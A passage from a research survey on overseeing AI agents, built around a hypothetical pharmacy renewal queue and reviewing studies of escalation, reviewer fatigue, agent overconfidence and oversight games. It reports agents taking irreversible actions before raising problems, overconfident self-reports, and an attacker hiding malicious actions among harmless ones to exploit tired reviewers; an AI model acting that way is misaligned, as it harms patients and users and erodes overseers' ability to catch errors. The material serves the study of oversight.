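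This support is modest because only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error, and the researchers had explored the data before choosing this split. The comparison also did not adjust for task difficulty, and a hard task can produce several errors without any of them causing the next. A recent error is a useful warning in either case, but extra checking can break a chain of errors only if one error leads to another.

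Yan and colleagues tested the control rule itself only in simulation, where it scored better than permanent autonomy or permanent human control. Its choices depended heavily on the fixed cost assigned to human operation. When they raised that cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its usual level in runs that began in autonomous mode, the share of time under human control fell from 76% to 14%, and errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. Before using such a rule, a clinic would have to decide how many hours of a pharmacist's time it would spend to prevent a harmful renewal.

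Errors in the renewal queue should cluster less than in a long coding session, because the agent starts afresh with each request and doesn't carry mistakes forward. A shared cause, such as the broken checker, would still produce a run of errors, but runs also occur by chance. If the agent makes an average of six independent errors in an eight-hour day, three or more will fall within the same clock hour about once every three days. A pharmacist who took over whenever that happened would often interrupt an agent that was working no worse than usual.

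### Loss of skill and vigilance

All these methods assume that the supervisor remains able to supervise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of agents erodes that ability: "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and the less prepared the operator is when the system needs help.

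The argument is that people become less vigilant when they watch a system that seldom needs attention, a passive counterpart to approval fatigue. Separately, they lose skill because the agent takes over the work on which they practised, and newcomers may never acquire that skill.

Mitchell and colleagues add a third danger, that poor supervision can make the agent harder to supervise. Developers may treat users' approval as evidence of good work and train their models on it. If tired supervisors approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training will produce more plans of that kind. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and reports no cases of it.

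This position paper relies on other people's research, including studies of people who used chatbots to write essays and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Little of this evidence comes from tracking supervisors of agents over time.

Anthropic's usage figures appear to contradict the argument that experience with an agent dulls people's attention. Experienced users interrupted almost twice as often per turn, which is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people stop paying attention once they trust the agent. The figures also fit an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the person must follow as it unfolds.

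The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's comparison included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published the results the following February, so even the most experienced had used the product for about five months at most, which is a short time to lose a professional skill. Users could also interrupt more often and still miss more of the dangerous actions. In Anthropic's later test of permission prompts, the catch rate was much lower among testers who had already answered many prompts, which fits a loss of vigilance. A more direct test than counting interruptions would be to plant harmless errors in the sessions of new and experienced users and compare how many each group caught.

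Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the loss of both attention and skill. Breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors do not depend on the supervisor being alert at a particular moment. Regular work without AI preserves skill, and supervisors who record their own judgement before seeing the agent's cannot simply adopt the agent's. Some remedies have drawbacks. For example, tracking how long people spend on each review can reveal fading attention, but it is also workplace surveillance that a manager could use against them.

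In the renewal queue, the pharmacist would stay in practice with opioid requests and the other cases the agent hands over, but would rarely decide an ordinary renewal. Experience with ordinary renewals helps a person recognise when a case is not ordinary. The network could have the pharmacist decide ten randomly chosen requests a day before seeing the agent's decisions, which would take half an hour at three minutes each. A month of 20 working days would yield 200 comparisons, in which an agent with a 1% error rate would make about two mistakes. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but the pharmacist would have practised by deciding 200 renewals unaided.

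## When the agent should hand a case to a person

A supervisor who watches an agent in real time has to notice which cases need attention. With escalation, conditions written in advance identify some of these cases, so pre-instruction determines when real-time oversight begins. A pharmacist who reviews escalated cases, for example, sees only those that meet the conditions, and even careful review cannot make up for conditions that select the wrong cases.

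*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes three ways a case can reach a person. The written specification can require review of a particular action, as the sample instructions do for opioids. The agent can ask for help, as it should when a record contradicts itself, but only if it recognises that it needs help. Software that oversees the whole system can also request a review when it finds a pattern that no single case shows, such as one clinic's rising share of refusals.

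### The usual triggers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, gives a typical rule: the agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would cost more than a set budget. Deployers can add triggers for high stakes, unfamiliar cases and suspicious patterns. Any of these triggers can send the pharmacist cases that the agent would have got right, or let errors through.

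If the irreversibility trigger were applied literally, the agent would send every renewal to the pharmacist, because taking a tablet cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of action: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can be put right with some effort or loss, and those that cannot be put right. A renewal can pass through the last three in a day, between entering the pharmacy's queue and the patient's first dose. The paper argues that better tools can make an action easier to undo, but a better model cannot. Holding non-urgent renewals in the pharmacy system for two hours would keep more of them cancellable without requiring anyone to review them.

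Stakes are hard to judge consistently. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted the agent to get their approval before sending an email, which had only moderate stakes but was irreversible and visible to other people. They worried less about a higher-stakes task whose result they could check. A supervisor who relies on instinct to decide which actions need approval may therefore cover embarrassing actions better than harmful ones. Reviewers may also disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe, while the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe.

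A novelty trigger compares a case with earlier ones, but only on the information it examines. It may not flag a drug request that a patient has made for ten years, even if the hospital wrote last week that the drug should be stopped. It may also flag a new packet size, which is usually harmless.

Pattern triggers can detect drift, but they produce false alarms when there are few cases. If a clinic sends 50 requests a week and the agent refuses 5% on average, chance alone will produce five or more refusals, at least double the average, in about one week in ten. A higher limit would reduce the false alarms but let a real pattern harm more patients before anyone looked.

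### When the agent is sure and wrong

The most natural trigger for handing a case to a person is the agent's own uncertainty, but this trigger misses the errors that matter most, which are the ones the agent does not suspect. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate whether agents had solved 100 difficult software tasks. After inspecting the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 77% chance of success when the true rate was 22%. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% against a true 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Across all the methods tested, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

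A stricter confidence threshold would not have fixed this, because the models' estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. Given one of each, the models would have ranked the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A drop in confidence during the work was no better a signal, because Claude's confidence fell in 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed.

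Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the models to look for bugs, instead of checking whether the work was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks with confident estimates fell from 72% to 45%. In one task, a one-line fix that failed had been given an 85% chance of working in an ordinary review, but only 25% in a bug-hunting review, which found that another part of the program would still drop the new information. For GPT, though, the new wording lowered estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the model became less confident but no better at telling them apart.

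A renewal agent that is right 99% of the time can be only slightly overconfident on average, but its confidence scores may still fail to show which decisions are wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the results, yet gives no information about which cases are wrong. If the agent reported 99% confidence in all 600 decisions and got six wrong, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the pharmacist find the six errors.

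Other results are more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was too high but still useful for ranking cases, so a clinic could review the least confident tenth even if the percentages were inaccurate. Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping, and its ability to rank successes above failures rose from near chance to between 68% and 85%. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks it would fail, while telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. A renewal agent trained this way might learn that transplant patients are difficult but still be unable to identify which of their cases it had got wrong.

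The agent must also stop before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. The agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models were below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight, discovered that no replacement was available, and only then raised the problem. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a task where more than one record matched the user's request. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match afterwards.

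These models are no longer the newest, and better ones may more often pause when they should. But the clinic network doesn't have to rely on the agent to do so. Software can hold a renewal, however confident the agent is, if the interaction checker returned nothing, the agent never opened a new hospital letter, or two records list different doses. The software can also send the pharmacist a random sample of renewals, which can turn up errors that nobody foresaw.

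### A threshold for review

A trigger needs a level at which it fires, and a simple calculation gives one. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *L* the loss from an error, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of a review, including the delay. Without review, the expected loss is *p × L*. With review, the errors that the reviewer misses still cost *p × (1 − d) × L*, and the review costs *c*. Review therefore pays when:

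*p × d × L > c*, or *p > c ÷ (d × L)*

Suppose an error costs $2,000 on average and a review costs $8. If the pharmacist catches 60% of errors, a review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 8 ÷ 1,200, or 0.67%. If the pharmacist catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to 8 ÷ 272, or 2.9%. The agent's average error rate of 1% lies between the two thresholds, so whether the network should review every case depends on what share of errors its pharmacists catch.

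Selective review could do better. Suppose a trigger flags 60 requests a day, and these contain three of the six errors. The chance of error is then 5% among the flagged requests, which is above both thresholds, and 0.56% among the other 540, which is below both.

| Per day | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 600: errors caught | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Loss avoided, minus $4,800 for review | $2,400 gain | $3,168 loss |
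| Review the 60 flagged: errors caught | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Loss avoided, minus $480 for review | $3,120 gain | $336 gain |

Selective review has the better financial result in both columns, but it catches fewer errors. A network that assigned a higher dollar cost to patient harm would review more requests. If an error with a blood thinner cost $50,000, review at a 60% catch rate would be justified whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.027%, and almost every blood thinner request would go to the pharmacist. Higher stakes should lower the chance of error that justifies a review.

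How well a system chooses which cases to hand to a person can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Letting the agent set its own threshold is risky because models differ widely in when they hand over a case. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use the same calculation but assume a perfect reviewer, so an agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least *1 − c ÷ L*, or 99.6% with the figures above. They gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%,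 while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. A provider that switched models could therefore change the pharmacist's workload even if the instructions stayed the same.

Telling the model how bad an error was compared with a handover helped if the model also reasoned at length. When an error counted as four times as bad as a handover, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without either the comparison or the long reasoning, and 87% with both. Training another model to do the calculation explicitly brought it to almost 100%, including on a kind of decision it had not trained on. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, which no one will supply for a real prescription. Without that figure, the trained model made the right choice about 84% of the time.

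The network can estimate *p* from past cases instead. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, trains a separate model to predict when the moderating model is wrong, then uses a separate set of cases to set the threshold. The threshold accounts for reviewers' time and penalizes needless reviews of correct decisions. For renewals, the network would need past requests that pharmacists had decided without seeing the agent's answer.

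### Reviewers who make things worse

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they do so with probability *f*, at a loss of *M* each time, review pays only when:

*p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M*

If *f* is 0.5% and *M* is also $2,000, the threshold rises from 0.67% to 1.5% at the higher catch rate, and from 2.9% to 6.4% at the lower one. If the network reviewed all 600 requests at the higher catch rate, the reviewers would correct 3.6 errors a day and introduce three.

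*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) combines both kinds of reviewer error in one number, *q*, the chance that the reviewer decides an escalated case correctly. Ignoring the cost of the agent's remaining work, the agent should hand over a case when its own chance of being right is below *q − c ÷ L*. If a pharmacist is right 99% of the time, the agent should hand over only cases where its own chance is below 98.6%. This version suits a reviewer who decides the case from scratch, while the catch rate suits one who checks the agent's answer.

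Escalating more cases can also lower the catch rate. Suppose the pharmacist catches 60% of the errors in the 60 flagged requests, or 1.8 a day. The network then fills the eight-hour day by adding 100 unflagged requests, which contain about half an error in total. If the extra work reduces the catch rate to 45%, the pharmacist will catch only 1.6 errors a day. Each added case costs $8 and also takes attention from the others.

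Turan's simulation assumes that reviewers tire. It found that a reviewer with twice the stamina should receive more cases, but still not all of them. When the reviewer could complete 50 reviews before tiring, the safest policy escalated 72% of actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% under full escalation. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such overload can develop long before a failure reveals it.

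### The Oversight Game

A threshold treats the reviewer's behaviour as fixed, but a person may decide how closely to look based on how often the agent asks. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the agent's and the person's choices together. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the person either trusts or oversees. Oversight changes the outcome only if the agent has asked, in which case the person can replace the proposed action or shut the system down.

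In the main version, both players receive the same payoff. They lose a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead and a little whenever the agent asks or the person oversees. The payoffs below use the penalties from the paper's first experiment but omit a small penalty for each step.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 0 if the action is safe, −50 if unsafe | −0.1 if safe, −50.1 if unsafe |
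| Agent asks | −0.1 if safe, −50.1 if unsafe | −0.2, with a safe action |

It is best for the agent to act and the person to trust it when the proposed action is safe, and for the agent to ask and the person to oversee when it is unsafe. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe combination of strategies exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and that neither the agent nor the person can then reduce oversight by changing strategy alone without making the system unsafe.

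They also prove that greater autonomy cannot harm the person under two conditions. First, the game has a "potential", a shared score that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes behaviour. Second, the part of the person's payoff outside this score does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, which they call the ask-burden assumption. If the agent gains by acting, the shared score rises and the rest of the person's payoff does not fall, so the person cannot lose. Identical payoffs satisfy both conditions, but then the result is nearly true by definition, since anything that benefits one player benefits the other equally.

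In the first experiment, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then added lava to the grid. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, with each player intervening in about 28% of steps, down from 50%.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an agent with access to email, payments or other tools received an incomplete request, such as one to place a first trade that didn't say what to buy. Language models played both the agent and the person. On 30 scenarios kept out of training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones.

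No human took part. Whenever the agent asked and the simulated reviewer oversaw, the next step was safe, so the reviewer had a catch rate of 100% that never fell with fatigue. Training also penalised the players for mistakes at points the researchers had marked as risky. A clinic would have to discover those points itself, often from harm that appears weeks later.

The payoffs can also keep both players in an unsafe pattern. If the agent always acts and the person always trusts, neither can prevent an unsafe action by changing alone, because oversight requires the agent to ask and the person to oversee. Both lose another 0.1 for trying. The players avoided this pattern in training because they began by choosing roughly at random, and with these penalties the agent gains from asking even if the person oversees only one time in 500. But if a pharmacist has stopped reading altogether, the agent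 gains nothing by asking.

The conditions for harmless autonomy may fail in the renewal queue too. Being asked keeps the pharmacist in practice, and losing that benefit when the agent acts alone could violate the ask-burden assumption. A provider paid for each renewal might also train its agent towards a different payoff from the clinic's. Overman and Bayati allow for small differences, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If each player's private interests are worth up to 0.1 a step and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the person could lose up to 40 when the agent switches to acting, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

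### Autonomy that the agent earns

A network could start by escalating almost every case, then adjust its thresholds to escalate fewer as evidence accumulates. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes doing this separately for each skill.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch people work | Guides its learning |
| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
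| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves each item before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the work under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

After the observation stage, an agent can be promoted only if people correct it less often than they did three batches earlier and the correction rate is below a fixed limit. If the system has a tested way to score quality, enough of the work must also score well. A person must then authorise the promotion. The system withdraws autonomy automatically if corrections become too frequent or the cases too unfamiliar. It is sensible to make demotion easier than promotion because needless supervision usually does less harm than continued errors. However, the rule requiring a lower correction rate needs an exception, since an agent with no corrections in either batch could never satisfy it.

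A correction rate is also a poor measure of errors, because it depends on the reviewer as much as the agent. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, a careful pharmacist who catches 60% of errors will correct 0.6% of its decisions, and a tired one who catches 13.6% will correct 0.14%. With a limit of 0.5%, the same agent would fail under the first pharmacist and pass under the second. Automatic demotion has the same weakness. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend monitoring reviewers and planting occasional test cases. The network could also base promotion on cases that the pharmacist decides before seeing the agent's answer.

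The evidence for the framework is thin. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, piloted it on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model as the judge. The pilot measured whether their system could improve the quality of professional advice and recover that quality after a change of topic, but not whether the rules promoted and demoted agents at the right times.

International guidance that followed a May 2026 meeting organised by Singapore recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Approval requirements can loosen as an agent proves reliable, so that more autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Under the guidance, developers should use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, while deployers choose the mix of approval, monitoring and batch review. The principle of earned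 autonomy leaves open how much evidence is enough, which is the hardest part to settle.

### Whether a good record carries over

If the agent gets 300 independent cases of one kind right in a row, and someone has checked them reliably, the network can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate on that kind of case is below 1%. A common blood-pressure drug might supply 300 cases within weeks, but a drug that patients request five times a week would take more than a year.

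The agent's overall error rate can hide failures on a rarely requested drug. In a month, the agent decides 12,000 requests and gets about 120 wrong. If it also got all 20 requests for a newly listed drug wrong, its error rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%.

Studies of other tasks give little reason to assume that an agent that is reliable on one kind of case will be reliable on another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was close to correct on average, but up to 38 percentage points too low on loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at recognising when not to act. An agent that has handled ordinary renewals very well may therefore still fail to hand the first unusual one to a person.

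The strongest reason to expect an agent's success on one kind of decision to carry over somewhat to another is that many decisions share a procedure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to compare costs, and it applied the method successfully to an unfamiliar kind of decision when it had the information it needed. If two blood-pressure drugs require the same tests and have the same warnings, success with one is reasonable evidence about the other. It is much weaker evidence about a drug for epilepsy, where stopping suddenly is dangerous. A new version of the agent's model would weaken the evidence for all of these drugs.

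The network could start each new kind of request at the draft tier and keep rare drugs there indefinitely. At three minutes a review, a drug with five requests a week would take the pharmacist only 15 minutes a week. A hundred such drugs would take 25 hours a week, so the network would have to group some of them, and a pharmacist would have to judge which were similar enough to share a record.

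## Experiments that compare early guidance with control during the work

A pharmacist with a spare hour could spend it improving the agent's instructions or checking its decisions. Few experiments show which is better, because few let people try both kinds of control on the same task. Yan's simulated day of 18 actions comes closest. In it, people who set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action. Yan had assigned every action to a category beforehand and software applied the rules exactly, so the gap did not come from an agent misreading its instructions. But a rule could only allow, forbid or defer a whole category, whereas the sample instructions for the renewal queue can express a purpose or a reason.

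Four other studies vary when people take part in an agent's work, but two of them simulate the people with a script or a language model.

### Ordering stock

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 volunteers play a stock-ordering game in class. Each player managed swimwear, a blazer and trousers in separate games, with demand based on real sales by the clothing company H&M. In every period, the player saw the current stock and past demand, an order went in, and the game then revealed how much customers wanted. Leftover stock cost money to hold, and customers who found none left without buying. The score compares the player's profit with an ideal:

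*normalised reward = profit ÷ profit from serving every customer with no stock left over*

A loss counts as zero. Each player was supposed to play once under each of three arrangements, which were randomly paired with the products, but some ran out of time, leaving 187 games. In the first arrangement, a standard formula recommended an order quantity and the player decided how much to order. In the second, an AI agent also recommended a quantity and explained it, and the player still decided. In the third, the agent placed the orders, and the player could type guidance for it every four periods.

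| Who placed the orders | Average reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 | – |
| Player, advised by the formula | 0.466 | 0.441–0.491 |
| Agent, guided by the player every four periods | 0.464 | 0.446–0.482 |
| Agent alone | 0.482 | 0.475–0.489 |
| Player, advised by the formula and the agent | 0.534 | 0.514–0.554 |

Players who made each order with the agent's advice did best. Their lead over the guided agent was 0.072 after adjustment for differences between players and products. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 8,000 experiments. These players also clearly beat the agent working alone.

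The gap between the guided agent and the agent alone is much less reliable. Baek and colleagues report no test of it, and the two intervals overlap. If the averages are treated as independent, the difference is 0.018, plus or minus 0.019, so the true difference could be zero. The experiment makes a large benefit from guidance unlikely, but it does not establish that guidance made the agent worse.

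The best arrangement could have come out ahead on average without anyone gaining from the collaboration, if weak players copied the agent and strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same product both with and without the agent's advice, so Baek and colleagues derived a minimum for the share of players who gained. For any score *t*:

*share who gained ≥ share at or below t without collaboration − share at or below t with it*

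The "without collaboration" score is the higher of each person's own score and the agent's. The largest gap over all values of *t* gives the best minimum, which was 60.5% for swimwear, 30.2% for the blazer and 35.9% for trousers. The two lower figures are weak evidence, because the largest gap between two curves tends to be above zero by chance, and each curve came from only about 20 players. For the blazer, where the agent was already strong, the average gain was slightly negative, though not reliably so.

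### What the players caught

The players' changes to the agent's recommendations show where the players helped. They often departed from its advice just after a jump in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more than it recommended towards autumn. Each trouser order had a 25% chance of never arriving, but the formula kept counting lost orders as stock on its way, so it recommended ordering too little. The agent sometimes missed this, and players ordered more than it advised.

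Players who could only give guidance noticed the same problems. One told the agent that "some orders may never arrive, make more generous orders". A player with the final say could enter a larger number immediately, while one giving guidance had to wait for the next pause. By then the agent might have placed several more orders, and the player still had to rely on it to turn "more generous" into a quantity. The experiment did not separate the effect of the delay from that of vague wording. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model, or more frequent and structured guidance, could narrow or reverse the gap.

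The guidance given every four periods was also only partly pre-instruction. Players wrote it after watching the agent and the market, so much of it corrected an agent that was already running. Before the first order, a player could have advised the agent to stock fewer blazers in summer, but a player who had never seen an order go missing would probably not have thought to write a rule about it. A purer test would have players write complete instructions, including what to do about overdue orders, and then leave the agent alone until the end.

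### Editing the plan or checking the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated the two stages more cleanly. The study recruited 347 online workers to use an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks or wrote unusually poor plans. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, check and correct each step, do both or do neither. The table gives the share of errands with a correct result.

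| | Agent carried out the steps alone | Person checked each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan left unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Person could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these averages differed reliably, partly because involvement helped with some errands and hurt with others. He and colleagues chose three errands where the agent's plan was good and three where it was flawed. The plan for a currency exchange combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got a correct result without editing that plan, and 10% to 13% did with editing. The plan for setting an alarm was already right, and letting people edit it cut the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone.

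Checking the steps helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. About 6% of results were correct when planning and execution were both automatic, compared with 23% when people checked the steps. Of the 717 errands with a perfect plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result. He et al. conclude that involvement in execution brings steadier benefits than involvement in planning. On average, though, checking the steps made almost no difference unless people could also edit the plan.

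Neither kind of involvement improved people's judgement of when to trust the agent. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as calibrated if a person trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a wrong one. This happened for about 50% of plans and 65% of results in all four groups. In the groups that could not edit plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan, almost the same as the 81% to 97% who trusted each good one. Involvement also made people less confident and increased their mental workload.

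Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single actions. That alone does not show that people exercise their judgement best when planning, because, as the alarm errand shows, they may readily change a plan and still make it worse.

### Early and late corrections to a research paper

In a long project, a mistake at one stage can limit what anyone can repair later. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system of agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The system ran on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes. No live person took part; scripts supplied the expert input, which was the same at a given stage in every mode that covered that stage.

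| When the input came | Stages covered | Valid papers | Average score out of 10 | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Before the experiments only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiments only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Two early checkpoints and one late | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Before and after the experiments | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
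| At every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early input covered the choice of literature, hypotheses and experimental design. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60. Late input covered the analysis, the draft and the final quality check, and it kept the paper's claims in line with its measurements. But it could not supply evidence that the experiments had failed to produce, so late input alone yielded only six valid papers.

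Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 50% for late input and 37.5% for early input, but those rates exclude topics that did not produce a valid paper. Across all ten topics, early and late input each led to three acceptable papers, and combining them led to seven.

The combined mode produced a better paper on one topic, a comparison of ways to test statistical models. In the fully automatic run, all eight methods returned identical zeros. The system wrote a paper about them anyway, and its check for invented numbers passed because the zeros were real measurements. In the combined mode, the scripted expert asked whether the methods gave different results and whether the paper's claims matched the logs. The resulting paper compared nine methods and scored 8, while the fully automatic one scored 4.

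Liu and colleagues think input at every stage did worse than the combined mode because most of it was plain approval, which added noise. This explanation is not fully convincing, since the every-stage mode should have received the same six useful inputs. Chance could explain part of the gap, because each mode ran once per topic and results vary between runs. When the researchers ran the fully automatic system three times per topic and kept the best paper, its average rose from 4.03 to 5.62, a larger gain than either early or late input gave alone. The experiment also used a script in place of a human reviewer, so it leaves out fatigue, a major drawback of having a real person approve 23 stages.

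### Simulated people in HAS-Bench

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated humans. GPT-4.1 played them and judged many of the results. The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining, and the paper tested five models as the agent.

Agents that worked as equal partners with a simulated human completed a larger share of tasks than fully automated agents, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The gain was 16.9 points for GPT-4.1, but the small model Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with a partner. The average gain partly reflects the benchmark's design, because many tasks depended on information that only the simulated human had.

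To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the full brief at the start of each of 145 coding and research tasks. They added a third level of participation, in which the simulated human also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point in the conversation.

| Tasks completed | Agent alone | Equal partners | Human also volunteered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
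| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Compared with the equal partners' results, the volunteered information turned 27 failures into successes, but it also turned 13 successes into failures. In research, seven of 20 became failures. Wu and colleagues found that the harmful input had come too early or had distracted the agent. Each task ran only once, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, but relevant guidance apparently does not always help.

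The best timing also depended on the problem. Wu and colleagues allowed GPT-4.1 only one form of human input at a time and counted how many of the tasks it had previously failed it could then solve. When a task had a hidden requirement, answering the agent's questions before it committed to a solution helped it solve 29% of these tasks, compared with 17% for commenting on its output. When a task needed repeated checking, answering questions helped it solve 14%, compared with 31% for comments. This fits the inventory game, where players could foresee the seasons but could only learn that orders were going missing by seeing it happen.

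For 35 tasks with protected actions, Wu and colleagues measured safety instead. The agent avoided unauthorised protected actions in all of them when the simulated human could approve or refuse actions, but in only 51% to 54% when the human could just answer questions or comment. The measure counts any approved action as safe, so a simulated human who approved everything would also score 100%. The test supports requiring approval for opioid renewals, but it cannot show that the person approving them will catch those that should be refused.

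### How the studies differ from the queue

None of these tasks put a patient's health or anyone's liberty at risk. They also differ from the renewal queue, and from one another, in ways that affect which kind of oversight works.

| | Task length | Feedback to the supervisor | Supervisor's skill | Time pressure | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | A series of orders for each product | Demand after every order | Classroom volunteers | Limited class time | Game profit, with no effect on grades |
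| He and colleagues | Six errands in about 30 to 40 minutes | Result of each step, for those who checked steps | Online workers | Mild, with pay based on expected time | A bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 stages per paper | None, because the input was scripted | Scripted expert input | None | A quality score |
| Wu and colleagues | Conversations of several turns | The agent's questions and output | Simulated by GPT-4.1 | None | A benchmark score |
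| Renewal queue | 600 short decisions a day | Often weeks later, or never | Trained pharmacist | 48 seconds per request | Patients' health |

The success of case-by-case control in the inventory game is the hardest result to apply to prescription renewals. Players learned the true demand after every order, so they could quickly see when the agent had misjudged it. A pharmacist who approves a wrong renewal usually sees no sign of the error. The game also didn't penalize players for the time they spent. Its result is therefore better evidence for having a pharmacist decide the 20 opioid requests, with time to read each record, than for having one approve all 600 requests.

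Knowledge of the wider situation is more likely to carry over. Players improved on the agent's blazer orders because they knew when people buy blazers, and that knowledge did not depend on fast feedback. A pharmacist may know that a local clinic has stopped taking blood tests this month. The pharmacist can use this when deciding individual requests, but adding it to the instructions applies it to every request, including those the pharmacist never sees.

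People in the study by He and colleagues also damaged good plans, a problem that matters more as agents improve. Half the plans in the study were good to begin with, whereas 99% of the renewal agent's decisions are right. Trained pharmacists who reviewed the whole queue would probably spoil a smaller share of good decisions than the online workers did of good plans, but they would have many more good decisions to spoil. People in the study also trusted flawed plans, and pharmacists might make the same mistake, because a renewal agent can explain a wrong decision as tidily as a right one.

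The limits of late correction in AutoResearchClaw apply more to the queue's design than to single renewals, which are too short to have distinct early and late stages. If the clinic network never connected hospital letters to the patient record, the agent would miss every warning in them, and so would a pharmacist who checked its decisions against the same record. Someone would have to notice the missing source before the agent started, or trace a harmful renewal back to it afterwards.

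## Safety when the agent decides every case in a queue

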